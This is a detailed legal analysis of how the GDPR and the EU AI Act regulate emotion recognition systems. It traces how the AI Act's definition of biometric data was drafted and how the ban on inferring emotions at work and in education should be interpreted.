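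The GDPR's principle of fairness applies whoever makes the decision. In *EU law and emotion data*, Häuselmann, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues (2023) discuss employers who use video software to detect job candidates' emotions. They think it reasonable to conclude that this breaches the principle, because the software's accuracy is doubtful, the data is sensitive and the employer has power over the applicant. But they concede that a human interviewer may cause similar problems, and that courts have given little guidance on what fairness requires. Employers and applicants therefore can't easily tell in advance whether a system is fair enough.

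The same article describes a test of eight commercial programs that recognise emotions in faces. Their accuracy ranged from 48% to 62%, and they were consistently less accurate on spontaneous expressions than on posed ones. Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, but how accurate the data must be depends on the purpose. Errors that would be unacceptable in hiring may be acceptable if a company uses anger scores only to decide which customers to call back first. The test results predate the large models now in use, so they better reflect software from the GDPR's first years than current products.

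The rules on transparency are stronger than Häuselmann and colleagues suggest. They argue that Article 13, which covers what controllers must tell people when collecting data from them, doesn't cover emotions, because software infers those afterwards. A call centre would have to tell callers that it intends to infer emotions and why, but not that it had labelled a particular caller as angry. They call this a loophole. But NAIH found a breach of Article 13, and *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) reads the provision as already requiring users of emotion recognition to tell people about it whenever the system processes personal data. The paper therefore questions what the disclosure duty proposed for the AI Act would add.

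Article 15 also gives people a right to a copy of the personal data that a controller holds about them, including a stored anger score. A customer of Budapest Bank could in principle have requested her score within the 45 days before the bank deleted it, but she would have had to know that the analysis existed, and the bank told nobody. If a system discards its scores at once, there is nothing to copy. Under the EDPB's guidelines on cameras, a controller that stores nothing can only reply that it is no longer processing any data about the person.

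Under Article 21(1) of the GDPR, a person can object to processing on grounds relating to her particular situation, and the controller must stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. Under Article 21(2), she can object to direct marketing without giving a reason, and the controller must always stop. NAIH applied Article 21(2) as well, because it considered trying to retain dissatisfied customers a form of marketing. Lewis Silkin thought this broad but probably correct. If other authorities followed NAIH, any company that scores callers' emotions to keep their business would have to let them refuse. Employees would gain much less, because assessing their work is not marketing. Employers also can't usually rely on employees' consent, because employees are rarely free to withhold it.

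A controller must also carry out an impact assessment before it starts processing that is likely to create a high risk. The definition of biometric data may affect whether an assessment is required even where Article 9 does not apply. *The GDPR & Speech Data* (2019) reports that most member states include biometric processing on their lists of activities that require one. Budapest Bank had carried out an assessment and rated its voice analysis as high-risk, partly because the software could profile and score people. But the assessment offered no real solution to the risks it identified, and NAIH criticised the bank for changing nothing after producing it.

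### When an inferred emotion counts as health data

Emotion data can also fall under Article 9 as data concerning health, which the GDPR defines as personal data related to someone's physical or mental health that reveal information about their health status. Häuselmann and colleagues argue that whether emotion data qualify depends on the signal the software analyses. They count heart rate, blood pressure, skin conductance and brain activity as health data, because Recital 35 includes information about a person's "physiological or biomedical state", but they exclude faces, voices and text. On this reading, a wristband that infers stress from the pulse would normally require explicit consent, while a camera that infers the same stress from a frown would not.

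This interpretation is plausible but not certain, because a recital isn't binding and the definition itself requires that the data reveal something about health status. A single pulse reading of 90 reveals very little. Regulators could reasonably distinguish between a pulse that a game measures for ten seconds and a record that a wristband builds over a year.

Häuselmann and colleagues argue less convincingly that inferred emotions can *never* be special category data, because Article 9 contains an exhaustive list that does not include them. Emotions as such are not listed, but mental health is covered, and their paper acknowledges that emotion data can reveal a mood disorder. Fabiano (2025) is less categorical, writing in *Affective Computing and Emotional Data* that emotional data "may be considered sensitive personal data". The classification should depend on what a particular set of data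 reveals. The wellness app can infer hardly anything about its user's health from one sad face, but six months of sad faces might suggest depression.

The EU's Court of Justice gave some support to this approach in August 2022, in case C-184/20. Lithuanian law required the head of a publicly funded body to file a declaration of interests, which an ethics commission published online. The declaration named the person's spouse or partner, and readers could deduce the person's sexual orientation from that name. The Court held that publishing such data was processing special category data, because Article 9 also covers data that reveal sensitive information indirectly, through comparison or deduction.

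In July 2023 the Court added in *Meta Platforms* (C-252/21) that the prohibition in Article 9 applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, and whether or not the controller set out to obtain it. The wellness app's maker therefore couldn't escape Article 9 by arguing that it only wanted to recommend music, or that the app was often wrong about signs of depression.

The ruling in C-184/20 also casts doubt on the EDPB's earlier statement, in its guidelines on cameras, that footage of someone in a wheelchair is not in itself special category data. A wheelchair reveals something about a person's health at least as directly as a partner's name reveals sexual orientation. The statement is now hard to defend unless the Court confines its ruling to cases in which someone publishes the data or actually draws the inference.

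However, C-184/20 brings little emotion recognition under Article 9. The Court broadened the ways in which data can reveal a category listed in that article, but it added no categories. When the electricity company infers from a caller's voice that he is angry about his bill, it infers only anger, which Article 9 doesn't list. The ruling would help him only if his anger revealed something that is listed. For example, a company that recorded viewers' faces during a politician's speech and noted who looked disgusted might well be processing data that reveal political opinions.

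The required strength of the second inference is also unsettled. A partner's name allows a fairly safe conclusion, but a flat voice on one call may be a sign of depression, a cold or a bad line. If any faint statistical hint were enough, nearly all recordings of people would be special category data, and a company would need explicit consent to keep an ordinary voicemail. The Court is unlikely to want that result, so there must be some threshold, but the Court did not define it in C-184/20.

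### How large the gap was

Häuselmann and colleagues conclude that the GDPR left a "significant gap in legal protection". Their strongest reason is the harm that emotion data can do. An airline could raise the price for a customer who seems anxious about getting a ticket, or a platform could advertise a video game to someone it has classified as sad. Neither company would need to identify anyone from their body, so the harm can occur whether or not the identification condition is met. They think emotion data deserve specific protection because such data are so closely tied to a person's sense of self.

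The Budapest Bank case indicates that the gap is smaller than that conclusion suggests. Without relying on Article 9, NAIH held that only consent could have justified the analysis, and it ordered the bank to stop inferring emotions. Article 9 would mainly have added a requirement for explicit consent from the start, and NAIH reached almost the same position through Article 6.

But the case against the bank was easy to make. It had told customers nothing about the analysis, given them no way to object, and acknowledged the risk in its own documents. A more careful company might announce the analysis at the start of each call, let callers refuse it, test the software properly and write a serious assessment of their interests. NAIH's remark about rare situations suggests that even this company would struggle to justify the analysis in Hungary. Article 6 would allow another authority to weigh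 the interests differently. Article 9 would leave much less room for disagreement, since it doesn't allow a company to rely on its commercial interests.

A controller that relies on legitimate interests assesses its own case and can start at once, and a regulator may review the assessment years later or never. Budapest Bank used its system for more than three years, and NAIH discovered it only by chance. Article 9 wouldn't necessarily have prevented this, because a bank that ignored its duty to inform customers might also have ignored a duty to ask for their consent. But under Article 9, a company that wanted to obey the law would have had a much clearer idea of what it required before buying the software.

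The classification also had consequences outside the GDPR. The Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms that has applied in full since February 2024, bans platforms from showing advertisements based on profiling with special category data. Häuselmann and colleagues point out that emotion data may fall outside this ban. A platform that inferred from an adult's voice that she was lonely could perhaps use this to target advertisements at her, though it could not use her inferred religion. The Act bans advertising to minors based on any profiling.

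The GDPR also did not protect people when the data about them was anonymous. Häuselmann and colleagues mention a billboard at Piccadilly Circus in London that chose advertisements by the age, gender and mood of the people in front of it. Companies that run such systems usually argue that they store only anonymous data, and some authorities seem to have agreed. If the companies are right, neither Article 9 nor the duties to inform people and let them object apply.

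## How the AI Act's definition was copied and then changed, 2021 to 2024

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The proposal defined an emotion recognition system as an AI system for "identifying or inferring emotions or intentions" from people's biometric data. Article 3(33) repeated the GDPR's definition of biometric data word for word, including the identification condition. Sumer and colleagues also quote the proposal's Recital 7, under which the term was "in line with and should be interpreted consistently with" the GDPR's.

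Copying the GDPR's definition would spare companies from having to work out separately under each law whether they held biometric data. The definition also suited the proposal's most contested rules on biometrics, which concerned police cameras that compare the faces of passers-by with a database. Those systems need data that can identify people. Emotion recognition works without identifying anyone, but the Commission had also defined it in terms of biometric data.

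### How the copied definition emptied the category

For the call centre's anger scorer, the proposal would have worked like this:

1. The software computes each caller's pitch and volume, which could hardly distinguish one caller from another.
2. These figures don't meet the identification condition, so they are not biometric data.
3. An emotion recognition system has to infer emotions from biometric data, so the anger scorer is not an emotion recognition system, although inferring emotions is all it does.
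4. The rules on emotion recognition systems therefore don't apply to the electricity company that uses it.

In 2021 the definition mainly affected Article 52(2), which required anyone using an emotion recognition system to inform the people exposed to it. The proposal didn't make emotion recognition high-risk in general. It listed only AI that police, border and asylum authorities use as a polygraph or to detect someone's emotional state, and those entries did not mention biometric data, so the definition could not narrow them. At first, a system outside the copied definition therefore escaped only the duty to inform, and the GDPR already required something similar for personal data. The definition mattered more once negotiators added emotion recognition in general to the high-risk list.

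Czarnocki (2021), in *Will new definitions of emotion recognition and biometric data hamper the objectives*, made this objection within months of the proposal. Czarnocki accepts the GDPR's definition for systems that recognise people, but argues that emotion recognition also uses data that are biometric in the technical sense but not the legal one, so the duty to inform people would not apply in most cases. Czarnocki adds that a flawed definition could distort later assessments of which AI systems the Act should prohibit. Czarnocki also notes that a system that infers emotions from something other than biometric data would fall outside the definition, a gap that removing the identification condition would not close.

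Whether the duty would have failed in *most* cases depends on how many products compute features that can identify people. Marshalkin's later measurements suggest that a small network trained only to classify emotions does not compute such features, but a product built on a general-purpose vision model may well do so. This weakens Czarnocki's estimate but does little to support the proposal. Häuselmann and colleagues describe software that detects job candidates' emotional states in video interviews, where the employer knows the candidates' names. Under the proposal, a candidate's right to know about the analysis could have depended on which kind of network the software's maker chose.

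Courts avoid readings that leave a rule with almost nothing to apply to, so a court might have read the proposal's definition broadly. The definition gives "facial images" as an example of biometric data, and judges could perhaps have treated any analysis of a face as sufficient. But that reading would have contradicted Recital 7, because under the GDPR even a facial image counts only if it meets the identification condition. It also would not have protected people whose voices the software analyses.

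### A ban that didn't need the definition

The EDPB and the EDPS proposed a much stricter rule two months after the Commission's proposal. In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 5/2021* (2021), they called the use of AI to infer people's emotions "highly undesirable" and asked for a general ban. They would have allowed exceptions only for "certain well-specified use-cases", namely health and research, with appropriate safeguards and if all other conditions of data protection law were met. They gave the example of patients for whom emotion recognition is important.

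The passage on emotions describes the practice to be banned as using AI to infer a person's emotions, and doesn't mention biometric data. This makes the proposed ban a source-neutral rule, meaning one that depends on the inference and not on the data behind it. The ban would have covered the anger scorer whether or not pitch and volume can identify a caller, and it would also have covered software that detects anger in a written complaint. The authorities thus avoided Czarnocki's problem without mentioning it. Their proposed ban on biometric categorisation, however, would have raised the question of what counts as biometric, because it covered systems that sort people "from biometrics" into groups by ethnicity, gender, or political or sexual orientation.

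The EDPB and EDPS give little argument for so wide a ban, which they discuss in a single paragraph. In the surrounding paragraphs, they appeal to human dignity and object to AI systems whose scientific validity is unproven, with the polygraph as an example. Those are good reasons to keep an unreliable lie detector out of an asylum interview, but weaker reasons to forbid a wellness app from scoring a user's mood at the user's request. The exception for health might not cover such an app. Still, the EDPB and EDPS were not alone among regulators, as the Hungarian authority took a similar view eight months later in its decision on Budapest Bank.

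The legislature eventually prohibited emotion inference only at work and in education, rather than adopting the general ban. Most emotion recognition would remain lawful subject to conditions, so the Act still needed a workable definition of it.

The authorities had more success with their request that the Act state in its articles, not only in its recitals, that data protection law applies to any personal data an AI system processes. They suggested putting this in Article 1, and the adopted Act includes it in Article 2(7). Because the GDPR applies separately, the legislature could widen the AI Act's definition of biometric data without changing companies' obligations under the GDPR.

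### A second term beside the first

In August 2021 the European Parliament released a study by Christiane Wendehorst and Yannic Duller that proposed a fix. According to Pingen's *Study on Biometric Recognition and Behavioural Detection* (2021), Parliament's policy department for citizens' rights had commissioned it at the request of the committees on legal affairs and petitions. The study covered the ethics of techniques ranging from biometric identification to emotion recognition and brain-computer interfaces, especially in public spaces.

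Digital Watch's *European Parliament publishes study on biometric profiling* summarises Wendehorst and Duller's recommendation to define emotion recognition and biometric categorisation using a new term, "biometrics-based data", instead of biometric data "as defined in the GDPR". Their description of biometric techniques refers to "physical, physiological or behavioural aspects of the human body" and includes classifying people as well as identifying them. The recommendation rests on their finding that most ethical issues with biometric data do not arise from collecting the data. If so, a definition based on what the collected data could reveal about identity is a poor guide to the harm.

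Wendehorst wanted a wider definition, but she did not want biometric techniques banned. According to the University of Vienna, she concluded when presenting the study that Europe should restrict them and regulate them further. She considered them intrusive because they reach into the body "and ultimately the human self", and because people cannot easily change their biometric features. The second concern applies more to identification than to emotion recognition, because a stolen face template remains useful for years, while an angry tone of voice soon passes.

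Parliament used the new term in the position it adopted on 14 June 2023. It defined "biometric data" by referring to Article 4(14) GDPR instead of copying the definition, and separately defined biometrics-based data as "data resulting from specific technical processing" relating to a person's "physical, physiological or behavioural signals". According to a recital, such data "may or may not allow or confirm the unique identification of a natural person". An emotion recognition system could use either kind of data, so the anger scorer would have counted as one even if its figures could not single out a caller.

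The new definition differed from the GDPR's in two other ways. It referred to "signals" where the GDPR has "characteristics", and Sumer and colleagues think the new word is broader. A pulse of 110 is plainly a signal from someone's body, but less clearly a characteristic of that person, since it may fall to 70 within minutes. Parliament's recital listed pulse frequency among its examples, along with facial expressions, movements, voice, keystrokes and gait, which removed any doubt that it was covered.

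Parliament also wrote "data" instead of "personal data", which would have mattered for systems such as the Piccadilly Circus billboard if it had been in the EU. Such a billboard may process no personal data, and therefore no biometric data under the GDPR, but it would still process biometrics-based data. Only Parliament's wording in the negotiations clearly covered emotion recognition in anonymous crowds, and its definition of an emotion recognition system accordingly mentioned groups as well as individuals.

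The drawback was that "biometrics-based data" and "biometric data" were easy to confuse. Each rule on biometrics would have had to specify which kind of data it covered, or name both. The distinction was also unclear. The recital described biometrics-based data as "additional" to biometric data, but a fingerprint template met both definitions because it also results from technical processing of the body.

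### Eleven deleted words

The member states' governments, negotiating in the Council, solved the problem more simply by deleting the words "which allow or confirm the unique identification of that natural person" from the definition and leaving the rest unchanged.

Sumer and colleagues date this change to November 2022, seven months before Parliament's vote. The final compromise text dates from that month and went to a meeting of ministers on 6 December for approval as the Council's official position, but the words may have been removed earlier. The Council works through successive drafts, written by whichever member state holds its presidency, and those on the AI Act all carried the title of the Commission's proposal. Slovenia wrote the first, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), dated 29 November. In its cover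 note, Slovenia said it had "fine-tuned" the definitions relating to biometrics to match changes in other provisions. This is weak evidence that the identification condition had already gone, because Slovenia also rewrote the definition of remote biometric identification and may have meant only that one.

France presented a complete text in June 2022, and Czechia then produced further drafts. The Council of the European Union (2022) circulated the fourth on 19 October with a list of changes since the third. The list includes even minor corrections to individual articles and recitals. It shows an addition to the definition of emotion recognition but no change to the definition of biometric data or to Recital 7, so Czechia probably did not delete the condition in that draft. If so, the condition was either already gone or removed in the last revision, after the meetings of 25 October and 8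 November. According to the final compromise, which the Council of the European Union (2022) issued on 25 November, the member states' ambassadors unanimously approved the text on 18 November. The condition had therefore been deleted by mid-November 2022.

When Parliament voted in June 2023, the Council had already settled on a definition without the identification condition, but Parliament kept the GDPR's definition and added a second term. Both institutions wanted the rules on emotion recognition to cover data that cannot identify anyone, and they disagreed only about how to word this.

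The Council did not explain the deletion. The summary at the front of its final compromise runs to several pages and covers details such as fines for small companies, but does not mention the change to the definition of biometric data. It does mention a new Article 52(2a), which emphasised the duty to tell people when someone uses an emotion recognition system on them. The Council most likely made the deletion because a stronger duty would have been pointless if the definition excluded most of these systems, but this is an inference.

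Deleting the identification requirement from the definition of biometric data had little effect on the rules on identification, because the definition of the system contained the same requirement. The Council of the European Union wanted remote biometric identification to be "defined functionally", as the identification of people at a distance by comparing their biometric data with data in a reference collection. A system that doesn't identify anyone falls outside this definition however broadly the law defines biometric data. The requirement affected emotion recognition only through the definition of the data, and it was the wrong requirement for that purpose.

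The Council only partly updated Recital 7 to reflect the deletion. It removed the statement that the Act's notion of biometric data "is in line with" the GDPR's, which was no longer true, but kept the instruction that the notion "should be interpreted consistently with" the GDPR's. Following that instruction literally would restore the condition that the Council had just deleted.

### The adopted definition

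Parliament and the Council reached a political agreement in December 2023. Parliament adopted the Act in March 2024 and the Council in May, and it was signed on 13 June 2024. The definition of biometric data in Article 3(34) matches the Council's version word for word. Sumer and colleagues write that the EU seems to have abandoned both the Commission's and Parliament's approaches in favour of a different definition, and their comparison of the drafts shows that this definition came from the Council.

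The table compares the four versions. Its last two columns show whether the call centre's anger scorer and an anonymous mood billboard would have counted as emotion recognition systems under each one.

| Version | Identification condition | Anger scorer using pitch and volume | Billboard that processes no personal data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | Copied from the GDPR | Probably not | No |
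| Council, November 2022 | Deleted | Yes | No |
| Parliament, June 2023 | Kept for biometric data, absent for biometrics-based data | Yes | Yes |
| Adopted Act, 2024 | Absent | Yes | No |

The deletion gave the negotiators a category that covers actual systems. Providers of emotion recognition software don't have to test whether the features they use could identify people before they know which rules apply, and they can't avoid the rules by choosing features that identify people poorly. The Act also needs only one term where Parliament would have used two. Because biometric categorisation depends on the same term, the deletion also widened the rules on software that uses people's faces to sort them by age or ethnic origin.

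The drafting history is strong evidence that the omission of the identification condition was deliberate, although the Council gave no reason for shortening the definition. The negotiators also had Parliament's version, which would have imported the condition by referring directly to Article 4(14) GDPR, but they chose the version without that reference. The drafters knew how to give a term the same meaning in both laws, because the first Council draft had defined "personal data" by referring to the GDPR.

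The definition of the data became broader, but the negotiators rejected several attempts to broaden what an emotion recognition system can infer. Parliament had wanted to include "thoughts" and "states of mind". The Czech presidency had added "psychological states", to make the definition "more complete and future proof". Santalu attributes this phrase to the Commission, but the Czech list of changes shows that it came from the Council. The adopted text returned to the Commission's "emotions or intentions". Recital 18 (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 18*) also excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, so a system that only detects a pilot's fatigue is not an emotion recognition system. Parliament's definition would easily have covered software that infers from a caller's voice that he is confused, but under the adopted definition a regulator first has to decide whether confusion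 is an emotion.

### What the negotiators left unclear

The old Recital 7 became Recital 14 and gained the sentence that lists emotion recognition among the uses of biometric data. It no longer requires an interpretation consistent with the GDPR's notion of biometric data, only one "in light of" it. The wording of the link to the GDPR therefore became weaker at each step:

| Version | How the recital relates the term to the GDPR's |
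|---|---|
| Commission, 2021 | "is in line with and should be interpreted consistently with" |
| Council, 2022 | "should be interpreted consistently with" |
| Adopted Act, 2024 | "interpreted in light of" |

This sequence suggests that the negotiators wanted the AI Act's definition to depend less on the GDPR's without separating the two entirely, but they did not explain what link remains. The GDPR could still help interpret the elements that both definitions share, such as whether information relates to an identifiable person. On that reading, Recital 14 is consistent with Article 3(34). But the recital is not limited to the shared elements, so anyone arguing for a narrower reading could still rely on the GDPR's identification condition, and the Commission's guidelines later had to address the competing interpretations.

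Both definitions require "specific technical processing", but the GDPR is less help in interpreting that phrase than the AI Act's Recital 14 implies. Neither law defines it. The GDPR comes closest in Recital 51, but that explanation depends on whether the processing allows identification, and it has no obvious equivalent under the AI Act, whose definition no longer includes the identification condition. Extracting 6,373 features from a voice is surely specific technical processing. It is harder to say whether measuring the average volume of a call counts, or cropping a picture so that it shows only a face. Deleting the identification condition made this question more important, because specific technical processing is now the main thing that distinguishes biometric data from an ordinary photograph or recording.

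The negotiators also kept the GDPR's two examples of biometric data, facial images and fingerprints, and dropped Parliament's list. The examples therefore include fingerprints, which do not reveal emotion, but no longer include voice and pulse, which emotion recognition software uses. Because the definition still refers to "characteristics" and not "signals", a company could argue that a momentary pulse rate is not a characteristic of a person. Parliament's list would have prevented this argument, which is probably wrong because the definition expressly includes physiological and behavioural characteristics, and behaviour also changes from one moment to the next.

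Giving one term two meanings is also inconvenient. The company behind the wellness app could truthfully write in its GDPR records that it processes no biometric data, if its features cannot identify anyone, but it would have to treat the same features as biometric data in its technical documentation under the AI Act. Sumer and colleagues call the Act's definition "logical and more comprehensive" for protecting fundamental rights, but warn that it may cause more confusion when read alongside the GDPR's. Their support for the broader definition is not independent of the original objection, and their warning carries more weight, because one of the co-authors is Czarnocki, who had asked for a new definition in 2021.

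## The ban on emotion inference at work and in education

The negotiators widened the definition of biometric data so that the AI Act's rules on emotion recognition would cover systems that cannot identify anyone. Yet the strictest of those rules, Article 5(1)(f), does not mention biometric data. It bans AI systems that "infer emotions of a natural person" at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025.

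Two days later, the European Commission published its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The guidelines limit the ban to inferences from biometric data and extend it to intentions as well as emotions, although the article mentions neither biometric data nor intentions. Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, follows the guidelines in *Prohibited practices*, but notes that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

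### What the article covers

The ban covers placing a system on the EU market, putting it into service for the specific purpose of inferring emotions, and using it. Providers and deployers can therefore both break it. If a software firm sold the call centre's anger scorer as a way to rate agents, the firm would break the ban by selling the system, and the electricity company would break it by using the system.

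How the ban applies is less clear when inferring emotions is only a side function. *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, gives the example of a meeting transcription program that can also infer emotions. A footnote in the guidelines suggests that, for a product on sale, the ability to infer emotions may be enough for the ban to apply. But the Commission accepts that companies may use emotion inference software on callers, and such software can usually infer the emotions of call-centre agents too, so ability alone can hardly be the test.

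The Commission interprets both settings broadly. A workplace is any physical or virtual space where people carry out tasks for an employer or another organisation they belong to, including shops, cars and temporary sites. The ban applies regardless of employment status, so it protects trainees, volunteers and contractors, as well as job applicants. Education includes public and private institutions for all ages, online or in person, and their admissions tests. The ban covers a language app that infers its users' emotions if a school requires its pupils to use it, but not if people use it on their own initiative.

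A call centre may not track its agents' anger by analysing their voices, but Article 5(1)(f) doesn't prohibit it from analysing callers in the same way, for example to help agents cope with angry customers. Since both people speak on the same line, the company would have to keep the software from analysing the agent's side. The Commission tolerates some overlap, such as when a stadium's cameras pick up security staff while scanning for aggressive fans, provided that the system isn't aimed at the staff and the operator makes sure that they don't suffer from it.

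The Commission would also let a call centre analyse agents' emotions for their own training, if the results don't reach the human resources department and can't affect promotion. The article contains no exception for training, so an employer who relies on the Commission's view risks the Court disagreeing with it.

The two exceptions that the article does contain are narrow in the Commission's view:

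- The medical exception covers therapeutic uses of certified medical devices, and assistance for people with autism or for people who are blind or deaf. It doesn't cover general monitoring of well-being, so a system that looks for burnout or depression among staff remains unlawful even if the employer means well.
- The safety exception covers threats to life and health, but not theft or fraud. An employer could measure the concentration of someone who works with dangerous chemicals, but could not then use the results to assess that person's performance.

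In both cases the employer must show an objective need and consider less intrusive alternatives. Member states may also protect workers more strictly, such as by banning emotion recognition at work even for medical purposes.

The maximum fine for breaking the ban is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses*. The GDPR's maximum is €20 million or 4%, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion would risk up to €700 million under the ban and up to €400 million under the GDPR. Actual fines can be far lower, such as the €650,000 that Budapest Bank had to pay.

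### Weak science and unequal power

Recital 44 gives two reasons for the ban, one of which is "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of systems that infer emotions. The shortcomings it lists are limited reliability, a lack of specificity and limited generalisability. The same three terms appear in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a 2019 review by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues, which the European Commission cites in a footnote.

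In the review, Barrett and her colleagues examined research on whether facial movements indicate six emotions: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. They found that people scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance would predict. But they concluded that the link is too weak for anyone to confidently infer an individual's emotion from a facial movement alone, such as anger from a scowl. Its reliability is limited because angry people often don't scowl, and it lacks specificity because people also scowl for other reasons, such as concentrating. Its generalisability is limited because expressions vary with culture and situation, and researchers had not studied this variation enough.

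Later research supports this conclusion, with some qualification. In 2021 the psychologists Juan Durán and José-Miguel Fernández-Dols combined studies that measured both what people felt and what their faces did. The average correlation between the strength of an emotion and its predicted expression was 0.30, so differences in one account for about 9% (0.30 squared) of the differences in the other.

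The same year, Alan Cowen and colleagues used a neural network to analyse 6 million videos from 144 countries and found that 16 kinds of facial expression tended to occur in similar contexts around the world. This weakens the claim that expressions differ greatly between cultures. But the study linked expressions to contexts, such as weddings or sports, and did not measure what the people in the videos felt. The link is also an average over millions of videos, which is too loose for an employer to judge whether a particular agent is angry.

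Better software would not remove the difficulty. Developers train these systems on emotion labels assigned by observers, so even a perfect score against such labels wouldn't show that the systems detect feelings.

The Dutch data protection authority called emotion recognition AI "dubious and risky" because it relies on controversial assumptions about how people express emotions, MLex reported in *Using AI for emotion recognition is 'risky,' Dutch privacy regulator warns* (2025). Denmark's Agency for Digital Government (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen) goes further in *Forbudt brug af AI*, explaining the ban by stating that AI cannot reliably infer people's emotions from data.

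The weak science behind emotion inference only partly justifies this ban. Most of the evidence concerns faces, while the ban also covers voices, posture and typing. Weak science also can't explain why the article protects call-centre agents but not callers, since an anger score is no more accurate for callers than for agents.

The other reason, unequal power, explains why the ban covers work and education. A customer who dislikes voice analysis can sometimes take her business elsewhere. An employee or pupil usually has to put up with it, and could miss out on a promotion or a good mark because of a wrong score. NAIH had reasoned similarly in the Budapest Bank case. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, NAIH required the bank to weigh its employees' interests separately from its customers' because employees are in a subordinate position.

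Neither reason for the ban depends on whether the data can identify anyone. A scowl is an equally unreliable sign of anger whether or not the software can tell one face from another. Unequal power does make it matter that the employer knows whose score it is seeing, but the employer already knows this from a login, a shift plan or the desk where the camera stands. If a call-centre agent's pay falls because of an anger score, she is no better off because her pitch and volume figures could not have identified her.

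*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) describes a newer ban, which has applied since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that create sexual images of an "identifiable natural person" without consent. It carries the same maximum fine as the ban on emotion inference. The legislature made identifiability a condition of the newer ban, where much of the harm comes from other people recognising the victim, but not of the ban on emotion inference.

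### Two terms the article leaves out

The European Commission starts from the definition of an emotion recognition system in Article 3(39), which covers identifying or inferring "emotions or intentions" from biometric data. It acknowledges that the ban doesn't use this defined term. It then argues as follows:

1. Recital 44 refers to systems that "identify or infer emotions", and a system generally has to identify an emotion before it can infer one. The ban therefore covers both.
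2. The Act's other rules on emotion recognition, namely the high-risk classification and the duty to inform people, use the definition in Article 3(39).
3. For consistency, the ban should have a similar scope to those rules. It therefore covers intentions as well as emotions, but only when the system infers them from biometric data.

The argument depends mostly on its third step, which isn't strong. A ban and a set of conditions for lawful use don't have to cover the same systems. The legislature could have decided to forbid employers to infer emotions from any source, while regulating emotion recognition elsewhere only when it uses biometric data. Such a law would be broader at work than elsewhere, as one would expect if unequal power is a reason for the ban.

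The article's wording supports this broader reading. The legislature defined "emotion recognition system" and used that term in other provisions, but here it wrote "AI systems to infer emotions". The next ban in the list, Article 5(1)(g) on biometric categorisation, is expressly limited to systems that sort people "based on their biometric data". If the drafters had wanted the same limit for emotion inference, they could have used the same words.

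The phrase also resembles one from 2021, when the EDPB and EDPS called for a ban on using AI "to infer emotions of a natural person". Their proposed ban did not depend on the source of the data. Nobody has shown that the legislature took the phrase from them, but a lawyer arguing that the ban covers written text could reasonably point to the similarity.

Recital 44 supports the Commission's position better than the Commission's argument about consistency does. It says that systems that infer people's emotions or intentions "on the basis of their biometric data" can discriminate against them and intrude on their rights, which suggests that the legislature had such systems in mind. However, the sentence on what the Act should prohibit refers more generally to detecting "the emotional state of individuals" at work and in education, without mentioning biometric data. A recital also cannot add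 a condition to an article whose wording is clear.

The size of the fines is another reason to read the ban narrowly, because people should be able to tell in advance what a law punishes. Read literally, the ban might cover an email program that warns an employee that her draft sounds angry. The legislature probably did not mean to expose her employer to a €35 million fine for that.

The same concern counts against the Commission's treatment of intentions, because here the guidelines make the ban wider than its wording. The Future of Privacy Forum gives the example of software that predicts who is about to resign from employees' facial expressions in meetings. Resigning is not an emotion, and a company that read only Article 5(1)(f) would have no reason to think the ban covered this prediction. The Forum reports that the Dutch data protection authority nevertheless agrees with the Commission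 that intentions are included. The Forum also writes that Recital 44 doesn't mention intentions. In fact, the recital mentions them in its sentence on discrimination, but not in its statement of what the Act should prohibit.

One of the Commission's examples involves only an intention. A supermarket or bank uses cameras to conclude that someone is about to commit a robbery, but the ban doesn't apply because the cameras are aimed at customers. For work and education, the nearest example is a system that infers from a student's voice or gestures that he is "furious and about to become violent". The ban's plain wording already covers this system because it infers fury. The dispute would matter for software that reported a risk of violence without inferring an emotion.

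A court that read the article literally would therefore apply the ban to inferring emotions from text but not to inferring only intentions. The Commission takes the opposite position on both points. It is hard to predict whether a court would limit the ban to biometric data, because the wording supports the literal reading while the recital and the fines support the Commission's. On intentions, the literal reading has the stronger case, because both the wording and the fines support it.

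The choice of reading also determines whether the definition of biometric data matters for the ban. Under the literal reading it doesn't, since the article never mentions such data. The Commission reads biometric data into the article, so it has to choose a definition, and it uses the AI Act's. In a footnote, it notes that this definition lacks the identification condition and that the GDPR's definition remains relevant under data protection law.

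The Future of Privacy Forum objects that the Commission seems to have disregarded Recital 14, which links the AI Act's concept of biometric data to the GDPR's. But the Forum also recognises that the GDPR's definition would exclude most emotion recognition systems from the ban, even though both reasons for the ban would fully apply to them.

### Typing rhythm and typed words

Suppose an insurance company wants to know which of its claims handlers are under stress. One product measures how long a handler holds down each key and how long she pauses between keys, then compares this with her usual pattern. Another picks out phrases such as "I can't keep up" from her messages to colleagues. Both products could give her the same stress score, and the company could use either score to decide whether to promote her.

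The European Commission considers that the ban covers inferring emotions from typing rhythm, because the way someone types is a behavioural characteristic, but not from the content of what they type. Its guidelines give the mild example of a system that analyses the style or tone of an article, but they exclude from the ban any system that infers emotions or sentiments from anything other than biometric data. The exclusion therefore appears to cover the analysis of employees' private messages too, although the GDPR still applies to that analysis.

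If the GDPR's definition applied, even the product that measures typing rhythm might fall outside the ban, provided that it used only crude figures such as the average length of a pause.

The exclusion of text also matters for call centres. The managers who told British agents that their software analysed only the technical content of calls were trying to calm them. In the EU, the same assurance would be a legal argument, because the ban, as the Commission reads it, might not cover software that analyses only words. A union that suspected that the software also analysed tone would need access to its technical documentation to find out.

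Stress is a borderline case. Recital 18 doesn't list stress among its examples of emotions, and it excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. The Commission evidently regards psychological stress as covered, since it says employers may not measure anxiety through stress levels and general stress monitoring doesn't qualify for the exceptions. A device would infer an emotion if it described the wearer as anxious, but not if it reported only a raised pulse.

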